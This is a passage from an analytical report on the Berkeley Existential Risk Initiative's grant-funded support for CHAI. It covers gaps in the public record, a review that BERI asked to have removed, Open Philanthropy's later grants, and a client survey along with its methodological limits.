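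Timelines covers BERI only until April 2018 and does not list a hire for CHAI. It names one programmer, Michael Keenan, whom BERI commissioned in December 2017 to work on an add-on that converts Google Docs into Markdown, a text format that some blogs require. The add-on could save researchers some reformatting, but this work is very different from implementing CHAI's algorithms. BERI may still have found an engineer, since such a list could easily omit a contractor who spent a few hours a week on CHAI's code.

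Research papers are not much more help in tracing the grant. By late 2019 BERI had reportedly supported a number of papers on AI safety, but they usually did not mention its support on the first page, where authors give their affiliations. Even a paper that thanked BERI would not show which donor had paid for the help. An engineer who worked with CHAI in the summer of 2018, for example, might have been paid from Open Philanthropy's grant or from one of the unrestricted gifts. The public record does not link any program or paper to the $403,890 grant.

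The AI virtual assistant from BERI's proposal is also hard to trace. According to a machine-written abstract, BERI's *Semi-annual report* (2018) included a plan for a "personal assistant program" that would save researchers time and attention. This sounds more like hiring human assistants than building the software BERI had proposed to develop with CHAI.

Some of this information may be in the confidential records that BERI planned to keep for its funders, but the reports it now publishes don't provide it. As of the July 2025 update to BERI's *Transparency* page, the annual reports listed there began with 2020. The page had financial statements for 2017 and for 2019 through 2023, but not for 2018, the only full calendar year in the grant period. BERI's tax filings can be used to check its total spending but would not normally show what each contractor did for CHAI.

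### A review that BERI asked to have removed

In December 2018, near the end of the grant's eighteen months, a long annual review of AI safety charities included a section on BERI that could have been a rare outside assessment of its work during that period. After publication, BERI asked the author to remove the section. The author "reluctantly" agreed as a professional courtesy, and withdrew any suggestion that BERI might be a good place to donate.

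That wording implies the section was at least partly favorable. BERI had also seen a draft before publication, so the review should not have surprised it. Neither side gave a reason for the request.

The most innocent explanation is that BERI did not want donations from the public. It had Tallinn's support by then, and a year later it told the same author that it was not seeking public money. The author's 2019 edition described BERI's work and grants, which suggests that BERI did not object to all outside coverage. But BERI could have turned down donations without asking a reviewer to delete a description of its work. Whatever the reason, donors and researchers lost an independent opinion of BERI when hardly anyone else was publishing one.

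### Open Philanthropy's later grants

Open Philanthropy kept funding BERI, and much of the money was for CHAI.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers for CHAI |
| November 2019 | $705,000 over two years | One year of machine learning researchers hired by BERI, two years of support for CHAI |
| January 2020 | $150,000 | General support, to help BERI find new collaborations |
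| After January 2020 | $100,000 | General support |
| After February 2022 | $500,000 over two years, reportedly raised to $1,050,000 in May 2025 | Stipends, software and computing for CHAI interns |

These are not all of Open Philanthropy's grants to BERI. There was at least one more in February 2022, for instance.

The first renewal came exactly eighteen months after the original award, when BERI's budget was due to run out. It covered only engineers, the first of the six roles in BERI's proposal. Perhaps CHAI had found the engineers more useful than the typesetter or the illustrator, or perhaps BERI could now pay for the cheaper roles from other sources.

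Open Philanthropy based the January 2019 grant on conversations with "various professors and students", which led it to believe that CHAI "could make more progress with more engineering support". It did not claim that the renewals proved the first grant had worked. Its judgment was about what CHAI needed next, and would make sense whether BERI's first engineer had been excellent or BERI had struggled to hire one and CHAI still lacked help. The professors and students were also likely to benefit from the grant if they worked at CHAI, and most researchers would accept an engineer they didn't have to pay for.

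Open Philanthropy also had reasons to renew the grant that had little to do with BERI's performance. It was already CHAI's main funder and wanted the center to succeed. Once BERI had contracts, a payroll and a working relationship with the center, funding it again was easier than finding a replacement.

On the other hand, Open Philanthropy could ask for BERI's confidential records, and Daniel Dewey investigated both the first grant and the two 2019 grants. If BERI had wasted most of the money or annoyed CHAI's researchers, he would probably have heard about it. The renewals are therefore fairly good evidence that the first grant did not go badly wrong, but much weaker evidence that CHAI got its money's worth.

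The internship grant is the clearest sign that CHAI continued to find BERI useful. Open Philanthropy gave its $200,000 grant for CHAI's students and postdocs to UC Berkeley, but sent the money for interns' stipends, software and computing through BERI. Interns usually stay for a few months and may come from anywhere, so they are closer to the short-term contractors BERI was set up to hire than to ordinary university employees. Open Philanthropy reportedly more than doubled the internship grant in May 2025, almost eight years after it first paid BERI to help CHAI.

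### What BERI's clients thought

In January 2022 BERI sent an anonymous questionnaire to 58 people it had helped, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations. It had helped 47 of these people in 2021, and the other 11 had worked with it particularly closely before then. BERI received 28 replies (48%) and later published the results.

On average, respondents reported that:

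- 35% of their projects that received BERI's help would probably not have happened without it;
- 54% would still have happened, but more slowly or with more of the respondent's time or effort;
- 1% of the projects that involved BERI were slower or more difficult because of it.

Based on the first two figures, BERI's help apparently made little difference to about 11% of projects. The last figure comes from a separate question that only 23 people answered. Twenty-two of them said BERI had hindered no projects, and one said it had hindered 20%.

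These are averages of people's answers, so they are not quite percentages of projects. For example, if one professor had a single project with BERI that would have failed without it, and another had nine that would have gone ahead anyway, their answers would be 100% and 0%. Those average to 50%, although BERI rescued only one project in ten. BERI acknowledged this problem in a footnote.

BERI published ten positive comments and four answers to a question about what people disliked. In the positive comments, one person praised BERI for help with processes that are "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible", and another doubted that they could have set up their organization without it. Asked what they disliked, one person could think of nothing and another only wanted more of BERI. A third had found BERI's advice good about 90% of the time but sometimes wished they had followed their own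 intuition. The fourth had lost BERI's support after leaving an eligible organization and had to move their operations elsewhere.

Half of the positive comments mentioned the respondent's contact at BERI. BERI had only one full-time core staff member until 2023, so several of these respondents may have been praising the same person. If so, BERI's good service depended heavily on one employee, who may not have worked there in 2017.

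The survey supports the idea behind the grant better than it supports the grant itself. Many researchers at several universities said BERI made their work possible or easier, as one would expect if universities provided this kind of help poorly. But BERI ran the survey and chose whom to ask, and people who disliked its service may have been less likely to reply. Respondents also had to guess what would have happened without BERI, and BERI did not ask how much they would have paid for its help.

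The survey has a more basic limitation as evidence about the 2017 grant, because most of the people BERI asked had received help in 2021, two years or more after the original eighteen months ended. BERI did not publish separate results for CHAI, so it is impossible to tell whether the center's researchers replied or, if they did, whether they were among the happiest respondents.

### BERI today

BERI grew fastest after the survey. In 2023 it took on twice as many new collaborators as in any previous year, according to BERI (2024), and its full-time core staff grew from one person to two. That is a very small team for 37 university groups, though it doesn't include the people BERI hired to work for those groups.

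BERI also became more open about its plans. Its 2017 proposal contained no forecasts, but its annual reports for 2020 and 2021 ended with predictions for the following year, and BERI also published goals for 2024.

By July 2022 BERI had received $100,000 from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. As part of a settlement, BERI later returned all the money it had received from FTX.

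By July 2025, BERI was registered as a public benefit organization in the Netherlands as well as a charity in the United States. Its mailing address was in Covina, near Los Angeles. According to a mirrored copy of its 2026 home page, BERI has supported more than 105 research groups and projects. That number is not directly comparable with the 37 groups of early 2024, because it appears to include past clients, and it covers fellowship programs and policy initiatives as well as university labs.
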